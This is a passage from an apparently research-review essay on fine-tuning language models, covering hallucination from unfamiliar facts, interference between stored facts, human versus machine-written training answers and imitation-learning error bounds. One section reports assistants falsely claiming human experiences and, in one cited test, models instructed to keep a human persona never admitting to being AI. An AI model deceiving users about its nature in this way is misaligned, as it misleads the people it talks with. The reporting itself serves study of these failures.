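Their main test can't establish that, because the model answered every question from the start. It got the Unknown questions wrong before and after the harmful part of training, so more guessing on them could not lower its score. The fall in accuracy had to come almost entirely from facts the model had known. Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer after pretraining, so they count together the facts a model has forgotten and those it still stores but fails to state.

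They also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown training examples with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, the ordinary model got about 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong. The model trained with the replaced answers got about 34 right and 21 wrong, and declined about 44. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% from the best stopping point to the end of training. Both explanations predict an improvement, because the replacement shows the model when to decline and also removes the need to store thousands of new facts.

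### Guesses that copy the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at the questions a model can't answer. They reasoned that when a training question is unfamiliar, the model has little to connect it to its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning one "blind guess" that does as well as possible over all such questions:

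$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. With SFT, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a user asked something unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction mainly on Llama 2 7B, using a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The trained model still favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved toward half B and half C. Another model, trained with the answers to unfamiliar questions spread evenly over all four letters, moved toward an even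 split instead.

A second test, on trivia questions, compared three sets of training answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So training a model on "I don't know" answers helps only if they are paired with questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

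Reinforcement learning followed the same rule. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random choice among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also lost 3 points for declining, but declined to answer them when there was no penalty. A reward model can also guess blindly, and one trained on data where all the unfamiliar answers were correct tended to rate false unfamiliar answers as correct.

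These experiments support the guessing argument for the questions it was meant to cover, those the model could not have answered. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reports that SFT turned over-cautious models into over-confident ones on questions about time. After SFT, the models declined fewer answerable questions but also answered more unanswerable ones, even when their training included examples of abstaining. Reinforcement learning helped on an easier set of questions but made this problem worse on a harder one.

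### New facts that disturb similar ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examined how fine-tuning affects a model's recall of facts it already knew. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. Its accuracy reached 93% within two epochs, while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%.

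Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might have learned to guess, it might have run out of room for facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions had otherwise identical wording, and the model learned all the facts of both kinds.

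After the model was trained on a million facts about realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. Training on facts about random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every scale up to a million facts. If limited capacity caused the loss, both kinds of facts should have been about equally harmful. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the same would be true if a habit of guessing caused it, because the model knew neither kind beforehand.

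They also made names of intermediate realism by replacing one or two pieces of a recombined name with random ones. Before training, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. Cosine similarity, the measure they used, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

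| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined, one piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The kind of answer hardly affected the size of the loss. With a million realistic names, the model lost 38 to 41 points whether it learned to pair them with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

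### How a memory can leak

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has its own list, $u_y$. The memory adds up one product for every stored fact, and the model recalls an answer by scoring each candidate against the subject's key:

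$$W = \sum_{x} u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

The answer with the highest score wins. If all the keys were at right angles, no fact would affect another. Similar subjects have similar keys, however, so training on one changes the scores for the others. For a new subject $j$ with answer $a$, one training step changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by:

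$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average of the answers weighted by the model's current probabilities, and angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Suppose the keys have length 1 and a step raises the score of Greece by 1 for Bergadena. If the keys overlap by 0.7, the same step raises the score of Greece by 0.7 for Milan. With an overlap of 0.1, the increase for Milan is only 0.1. After many such steps, Greece may outscore Italy for Milan, in which case the model has lost the fact that Milan is in Italy.

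If this account is right, the model should also lose shaky facts first, because their right answers have a smaller lead over the wrong ones. In the experiment with real facts, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on HighlyKnown questions.

The theory is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. It predicts that forgetting depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. By the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should disturb the memory about 40 times as much as 10,000 recombined names (1,000,000 × 0.45² against 10,000 × 0.71²), but they actually did less damage. Raw similarity may be a poor measure of overlap, perhaps because even unrelated names share part of their representation. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory predicts which conditions are worse. They also assume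 that keys stay fixed during training, but in their own measurements the keys of known places moved, and they moved about twice as far when the new names were realistic.

### Protecting the old facts

If interference is the cause, a model should keep its old facts when training prevents its predictions from drifting. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy as the teacher, and continued training on known and unknown facts with an added penalty. In outline, the loss was:

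$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}, \pi)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the teacher. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned 93% of the new facts instead of 95%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, showed a similar benefit.

Self-distillation, which restricts changes to the network's predictions, left accuracy on the old facts at 91%, compared with 80% to 83% for several methods that restrict changes to its weights. In the test with recombined names, the penalty worked nearly as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but had no useful effect when it covered 76 random tokens. These results are consistent with the idea that plausible answers compete with one another.

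A simpler option for developers who don't want to teach new facts is to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

They repeated the comparison on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with plain SFT and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce the quality of the answers. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

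None of these tests measured how the model responded to questions it had never been able to answer. The teacher had trained on a set in which every question had an answer, so keeping the model close to the teacher could preserve a habit of guessing along with the facts.

### Could a habit cause the same damage?

The random identifiers are good evidence against a guessing habit that spreads to every question, but they don't rule out a narrower one. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city, so it might learn to treat such strings as a separate category and still answer questions about cities as before. The graded names don't settle this, because the more realistic a name is, the harder it is to tell from a real one. Interference explains the effect of scale better, since it builds up with each new fact, while a habit should not need a million examples to form.

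Facts about invented names may also differ from the unknown facts in real demonstrations, where the model has usually heard of the person or place and lacks only the particular fact. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented names in 2024 for this reason.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggest how a habit might damage a model's recall of facts it knows. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a model about some of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning questions of one kind, such as those about universities, were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people it knew. It also got worse at other kinds of question. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained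 no known facts of the same kind.

Dang and colleagues found that the model had begun to attend less to the person's name when producing the answer. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy. One plausible explanation is that the model learns to rely less on names when all of them are unfamiliar, because they do little to help it predict the answer. It would then be making Kang's blind guess even about people it knows. The lost facts would still be in the network, but the model would no longer retrieve them.

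### Changing only the share of known facts

Becker and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary written answers. Using the labels from Recall Rewrite, their method for removing claims a model doesn't know, they built three training sets with the same prompts. Each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims in the answers that required knowledge, the base model knew all, half or none. They then asked each trained model for 500 biographies:

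| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

Most of the difference in FActScore comes from refusals, which count as fully supported. Without refusals, the averages are about 47, 37 and 38. Part of the remaining gap is probably because the first model declined to write about the most obscure people.

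The refusals are more telling. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers contained nothing unknown to it refused often. For that model, not knowing the facts was a useful sign that it should refuse. The other two were also trained on confident answers full of claims they didn't know, which made the sign unreliable, much as in Kang's test with randomly placed refusals. These two also refused less reliably on questions about invented things. Interference between facts doesn't obviously explain any of these results.

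Becker and colleagues did not control the number of claims per answer, which fell from 16.5 to 13.8 and then to 12.6 because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. The largest drop in claims coincides with the largest drop in the score, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of unknown ones. Shorter training answers seem unlikely to make a model refuse less, but nobody has tested that. The result also comes from one base model and one dataset.

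### One experiment for both

The two explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. Kaplan and colleagues show that interference is a major cause of models losing facts they knew, which the original guessing argument did not address. Kang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues show that training answers affect whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks the facts, which Kaplan and colleagues did not measure. The explanations do conflict over Gekhman and colleagues' idea that learning to guess also makes a model answer known questions wrongly. The evidence on that question favors interference, though Dang and colleagues' results suggest that a learned habit of guessing may also contribute.

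One experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would first train a model to answer the questions it knows and say "I don't know" to the rest, as Gekhman and colleagues did by replacing the answers to Unknown questions. They would then fine-tune copies of that model on new facts, some with realistic names and others with random identifiers, with and without self-distillation. They would train a control copy only on known facts. Finally, they would test every copy on two sets of new questions, one HighlyKnown and one Unknown to the original base model, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

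| If the new facts cause | HighlyKnown questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only interference | More wrong answers | Still mostly "I don't know" |
| Only guessing where knowledge is missing | Still mostly right | Wrong answers replace "I don't know" |

Existing results suggest that both columns would get worse. For each HighlyKnown question that a copy got wrong, the researchers could repeat the ten prompts and the sampling to see whether the copy had lost the fact or the fact had become harder to retrieve. They could use the copies trained with self-distillation to test whether the two problems have separate causes. If those copies kept their old facts but still began to guess on Unknown questions, preserving a model's knowledge would not be enough to make it admit when it doesn't know an answer.

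## Is the trouble who wrote the text, or how unfamiliar it is?

A model often learns less from a human-written answer than from one written by another model, even when the human answer is correct and the model could have worked it out. One explanation is that people write things that are false when a machine repeats them. A competing explanation is that human wording is improbable under the model, and improbable text is hard to learn from, whoever wrote it. Developers should look for particular sentences to remove if the first explanation is right, and reword the answers or choose more familiar ones if the second is.

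### Sentences that are false coming from a machine

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common such sentences are in the text that developers use to build chatbots. They took about 100 two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources. People wrote seven of the sources, and the chatbots Blender and Blender 2 wrote the replies in the other two. Crowd workers rated, on a five-point scale, whether a machine could truthfully say the second turn. Some imagined a futuristic humanoid robot, others a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker. A reply counted as impossible if its mean or median rating was below 3.

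| Source | Replies judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Booking restaurants and travel | Almost none |
| Asking for charity donations; listening sympathetically | About 10% each |
| Chatting about Wikipedia articles | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Strangers getting to know each other | About 30% |
| Blender's own replies | About a third |
| Personal profiles written for use in chats | About half |

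Blender once told a user, "I have an older sister, she's my best friend", and all four raters gave the statement the lowest possible score. When another user wondered whether Blender 2 was a human or a computer, it replied that it thought it was human.

Blender's developers had trained it on Reddit and on conversations much like the others in the table. It made impossible claims about as often as the strangers getting to know each other did, as one would expect if it was copying its training data. Giving the machine a body hardly helped. Excluding the bookings, the average rating was 3.62 for the robot and 3.48 for the chatbot, perhaps because some claims, such as having a sister, are impossible for both.

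The ratings are noisy. Gros and colleagues discarded more than half of the surveys as careless, and each remaining question had about four raters. They also told GPT-3 that it was an AI assistant and gave it prompts chosen to draw out impossible replies. About 17% of the largest version's replies were still impossible, and much smaller versions did about as well.

### What newer assistants claim

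Developers have since trained assistants not to talk this way. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) describes one team that used reinforcement learning to stop a chatbot from claiming bodily experiences. It also quotes an assistant that was asked whether it loved the feeling of sun on its skin and replied that it had no physical form.

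Some assistants still make these claims. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each assistant had 960 five-turn conversations with a simulated user. The most common human-like behaviors were saying "I" and validating the user's feelings. But one assistant, asked how it handled uncomfortable situations, said that deep breaths helped and that it sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes. For most of the 14 behaviors studied, more than half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss them.

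A prompt can also bring the claims back. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three models answer relatives of people with dementia as a fellow caregiver would. Llama 3.1 8B invented a past, with lines such as "I've been there too", while GPT-4o mini wrote that many caregivers share such feelings. Words like "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of real caregivers' replies, 1.7% of Llama's and 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher test. Researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked whether they were AI, and the models did not admit it in any of their 300 replies.

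The models were following instructions in both tests, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning on human answers contributed. Most of the models also date from 2024 or early 2025. Still, later training seems to have taught assistants when to avoid human claims without removing their ability to make them.

Correct solutions to algebra problems can also teach a model badly, even though they rarely contain false personal claims of this kind. To explain this, researchers have looked at how familiar the text is to the model.

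### Perplexity

The usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model is its perplexity, which *Compute as Teacher* (2025) defines for an answer of $n$ tokens as:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss averaged over the tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The answer "It is Canberra" had a total loss of 2.41 over three tokens, so its perplexity is about 2.2.

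Most of that came from the one word that stated a fact, which shows a weakness of the measure. An answer can have high perplexity because its wording is odd, because it contains a fact the model doesn't know, or because its reasoning is beyond the model. *PPL-Factory* (2026) uses perplexity to measure how difficult an example is.

### Wrong solutions that taught more than right ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, solve each training problem up to 64 times. They sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right, then fine-tuned smaller models on the right ones, the wrong ones or the human-written ones. They also had the large model paraphrase some of the human solutions. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K grade-school problems and MBPP short programming tasks. The table gives the best accuracy each model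 reached during training:

| Test | Model trained | Human solutions | Machine solutions, wrong answers | Machine solutions, right answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| MATH | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 23% | 22% | |
| MATH | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% | |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% | |
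| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% | |
| MBPP | Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| MBPP | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

The wrong solutions were often mostly right. In one problem, someone divides 24 kilos of sugar among four bags and loses half of one bag. The solution correctly gives 6 kilos for each full bag and 3 for the torn one, but its last step counts the other three bags at 3 kilos each. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had faulty reasoning.

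Correctness still mattered. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, Gemma 2 2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Countdown had no human solutions to compare with.

The table reports each run's highest test score at any point in training, which makes some of the differences look more reliable than they are. Averaged over all of training, Llama scored 17% on MATH with human solutions and 15% with wrong ones, so its apparent gain from wrong solutions may be luck. The results for the smallest Gemma are more reliable. Over five repetitions, it averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong ones and 22.3% with right ones.

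The models also scored no better on MATH after training on thousands of human solutions than they had before any fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt. Gemma 2 2B scored 17% and Llama scored 19% in both cases.

### A small drop in perplexity

Chandra and colleagues argue that the machine solutions worked better because they were closer to what the trained models would write. When training on MATH began, Gemma 2 2B had a loss of 0.86 per token on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct machine solutions.

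But another of their experiments shows that low loss alone does not make solutions good training data. They asked the large model for solutions full of invented formulas, such as the ratio of lemons to lemonade multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons. The small model's starting loss on these was 0.59, almost the same as on the correct solutions. After training on them, it scored 8%, compared with 23% after training on the correct solutions and 17% after training on the much less familiar human ones.

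The paraphrases were meant to test familiarity directly by changing the wording of the human solutions but not the mathematics. They lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.03 per token. The starting losses on human and machine solutions differed by 0.29, so if the two measurements are comparable, paraphrasing closed about a tenth of the gap in familiarity. Yet it brought half of the gain in accuracy for the smaller Gemma, and the larger one did better with paraphrases than with the machine's own solutions.

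This doesn't refute the explanation, because an average can hide large changes at a few tokens. Over a 200-token answer, 0.03 per token makes the whole text about 500 times as probable. If most of that came from two or three tokens to which the model had given very low probability, it might matter a good deal.

Paraphrasing may instead have helped by teaching the model to present its answer properly and spell out its steps. Chandra and colleagues print one paraphrase, about the chance that a random point in a square lies within a circle. It ends with a line beginning "Final Answer", which the test prompt asks for and the human solution lacks. It also states the formula for a circle's area, where the human went straight to the number. This explanation assumes that the other paraphrases are similar, and it can't be complete, because paraphrasing also helped on programming tasks, where the test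 simply runs the code. On those tasks, though, the paraphraser may have written cleaner programs than the crowd workers did.

### Steps, length and a stronger author

Machine-written solutions are longer than human ones, usually include more steps, and may have a more capable author. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tried to separate the effects of these differences. They fine-tuned two older assistants, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 answers at a time. Training on GPT-4's answers nearly always improved the models more than training on human ones, and it did less harm to their performance on other tasks. Human algebra solutions lowered Mistral's score on grade-school mathematics from 41% to 26%, while GPT-4's raised it to 55%.

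Extra steps did not explain this. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for step-by-step algebra solutions, the average length rose from 329 to 452 tokens and Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%. When GPT-4 instead expanded the human solutions to 484 tokens, accuracy was 22.3%, barely better than the 20.6% from the originals. So having a strong model add detail is not enough if the solution keeps the human's structure.

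Short answers could also work well as training data. In one test, Mistral wrote the answers and GPT-4 corrected only the mistakes. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own (134 tokens against 165) and more familiar to Mistral, with a perplexity of 2.5 against 3.8. Averaged over five tasks, Mistral scored equally well after training on either set. This fits the familiarity explanation if the corrected answers were worse in other ways, as Ren and colleagues expected, but it doesn't show that lower perplexity always brings higher scores.

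Their most direct test had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers. They then compared the versions with lower and higher perplexity, so that author and content stayed the same. For Mistral, with perplexity in brackets:

| Task | More familiar wording | Less familiar wording | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 60.0% (2.2) | 54.7% (5.6) | 43.4% |
| Algebra | 30.3% (2.1) | 23.1% (4.7) | 20.6% |
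| Common-sense questions | 72.2% (6.2) | 70.2% (11.1) | 68.0% |

Ren and colleagues repeated this with Llama and with answers by Claude. The more familiar wording did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of nearly five percentage points. These results are much better evidence for an effect of familiarity than the paraphrases in *Shape of Thought*, because the difference in perplexity between the wordings is large.

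One flaw in this comparison is that paraphrasing may have introduced errors or awkward phrasing into the unfamiliar versions. The familiar versions seem to be the original answers, since with Claude they gave exactly the same scores as the originals in all six cases, so only the unfamiliar versions would be paraphrases. Even so, the unfamiliar versions taught Mistral more than human answers did. If the scores are taken at face value, wording explains between a third and three quarters of the gap in the table. The rest has some other cause, unless the human answers were even less familiar than the unfamiliar versions.

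To remove the stronger author, Ren and colleagues had Mistral restate the human answers itself, much like the rewriting methods described earlier. This raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though Mistral got only 74% of the restatements right and the researchers discarded the rest.

Other studies also found that the best author is not always the best teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi K3 scored highest of the teachers on a test of learning from documents, but a student trained on its answers did only about as well as one trained on answers from another model, GLM-5.2. The student learned to reason for as long as Kimi K3, but not as well. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that Qwen3 14B, GPT-5 mini and legal experts wrote of court opinions. Small models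 learned best from Qwen3 14B's summaries, and for all four sizes of student, the ranking of the teachers matched the ranking of their summaries by perplexity.

### Choosing the most probable answer

If familiarity matters, developers could collect several answers to each question and keep the one that suits their model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) propose this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. Their method, GRAPE, chooses from the set $\mathcal{R}(x)$ of collected answers the one that the base model finds most probable:

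$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

In a controlled test, they gathered answers to about 80,000 reasoning and programming questions from six models and removed those with wrong results. They compared GRAPE's choices with the dataset's original answers, with answers by the strongest of the six models (Llama 3.1 405B) and with a random selection three times as large. These are average scores on mathematics and programming tests:

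| Model trained | Original answers | Strongest author | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

All the new answers reached correct results, so wrong answers can't explain the differences between these columns. An answer's fit with the student evidently mattered more than how strong its author was. The method also worked on ordinary training data. Trained on answers chosen from a pool covering 350,000 instructions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 with the most probable answers, 32.8 with random ones and 30.8 with the least probable.

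Length is harder to exclude, because this rule also favors short answers. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, whereas perplexity averages over tokens. One test held the author fixed by choosing among ten answers that Qwen 2.5 72B wrote to each question. A Mistral model trained on the chosen answers won 33.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, compared with 24.3% for one trained on an existing set of Qwen's answers. Correcting for the length of the model's replies reduced the advantage from 8.8 points to 2.3.

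### When less familiar text teaches more

If familiarity were all that mattered, a model should learn best from its own answers. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this, training on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same base model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 with those answers and 36.8 with the original ones, a drop they attribute to a lack of variety.

Training on human answers sometimes works better than training on a model's own. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers to common-sense questions, keeping only those that picked the right option, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on human explanations. Many of Mistral's answers had reached the right option through unsound reasoning, and their familiarity didn't make up for that. In *Shape of Thought*, Gemma 2 2B scored 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong solutions and 17%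 after training on human ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned as much from human solutions as from any model's, probably because it had already trained on so much mathematics that it had little left to gain.

The student's size also matters. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on probable answers makes early progress faster and steadier, especially for small models, but that larger models trained for longer benefit increasingly from improbable answers. Small models often fail to learn from improbable answers, and their output becomes shallow or repetitive. Most of the models in this debate have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the case for familiar text may be weaker for the far larger models that companies sell.

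*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) helps explain why. Its method for choosing a teacher has each candidate restate the problem in its own words, then picks the one whose first 100 tokens are most probable under the student model. Without the restatement, the student's loss on the first tokens of the reasoning did not predict how well it would do after training. An unusual way of breaking up a problem is improbable because the student would be unlikely to produce it, so a filter for familiar text removes it. On this view, developers should want familiar wording and, where the student can follow them, unfamiliar ideas, but perplexity does not distinguish unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar ideas.

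Familiarity can't be used to identify false claims of human experience either. Base models learn from text in which people often mention their sisters, so "I have an older sister" is probably more familiar to them than "I'm a program and have no family." Choosing or rewording answers for familiarity could therefore leave the false claim in place. Someone has to search for such claims by meaning. The best classifier that Gros and colleagues trained in 2022 caught 84% of the replies that were impossible for a machine, but only 41% of the replies it flagged were impossible. Language models are better at this. For most of the behaviors that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, human raters agreed with more than 85% of what the language-model judges flagged.

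## Must the model practice on its own output?

Developers can reword a human answer or choose one more familiar to the model, but the model still trains on text it did not write. If its early mistakes during use lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, better demonstrations may not help, because even a perfect one doesn't show how to recover from those mistakes. The model would then have to train on-policy, on answers it writes itself.

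### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such mistakes can cost. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. Then:

$$\text{extra cost of the copy} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is there because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps.

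A model that writes a 500-token answer with an error rate of 0.1% per token has a 39% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If it always recovered at once, it would average 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 errors per answer. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 250 errors, or half the tokens. If the model never recovered, so that every token after the first error was also wrong, it would average about 107 wrong tokens, still below the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula that gives about 92 if a second error can cancel the first.

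A bound above $T$ is uninformative, because each of the $T$ steps adds at most 1 to the total loss. The bound exceeds $T$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than $1/T$. At an error rate of 1%, the bound for a 500-token answer is 2,500. The model may still do well, but we can't infer that from the theorem.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it got into with the action the expert would have taken there. These labels join the training data, the learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion has the same form. The bound becomes, apart from a small constant:

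$$\text{extra cost of the copy} \le uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 250 to 0.5. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger then has no advantage. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is also now measured on the situations the learner gets into, which may be harder than the expert's.

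Roboticists have found DAgger awkward for human teachers. In its general form, control switches at random between the person and the robot during data collection. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, describe this as unnatural for the person and a source of noisier demonstrations. They argue that better data can be as effective as a better algorithm. For example, adding small disturbances to the controls during a demonstration makes the expert show how to recover from them. The equivalent in text would be an answer that contains a mistake and its correction, but people usually remove both before anyone else reads the answer.

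### When copying is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that copying does not have to get worse as tasks get longer. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that it trains with the logarithmic loss, as SFT does, instead of just counting errors. For the length of the task to drop out, the learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and the reward for the whole task must stay below a fixed limit $R$. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then:

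$$\text{reward lost by copying} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could end up with, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the learner has a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations. With $\delta$ at 5%, the copy's accuracy is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the answers have 50 tokens or 5,000. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so the 1.4-point figure is only an illustration.

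In the proof, an answer counts as lost as soon as the learner departs from the expert anywhere in it. Until that point the two have written the same text, so the chance of a departure is the same on the learner's text as on the expert's. In the 500-token example, that chance is 39%. On a question with one right answer, the learner can therefore score at most 39 percentage points below the expert, however badly it continues after its first departure.

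The two theories differ mainly in that Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task grows longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations give the model more steps to learn from. Because the model uses the same parameters at every step, its error rate per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises.

Because people vary their answers, copying them takes more data. The loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. But under the same assumptions, consulting the expert during training brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues also trained models to copy an expert on a simulated walking task and on the Atari game Beam Rider, and found that longer tasks did not make the copies worse. Their results for text were similar but less clear.

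The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy, which is doubtful for human-written answers. This assumption fails when the writer relied on a fact missing from the prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out the guessing that Gao described.

### When demonstrations contain slips

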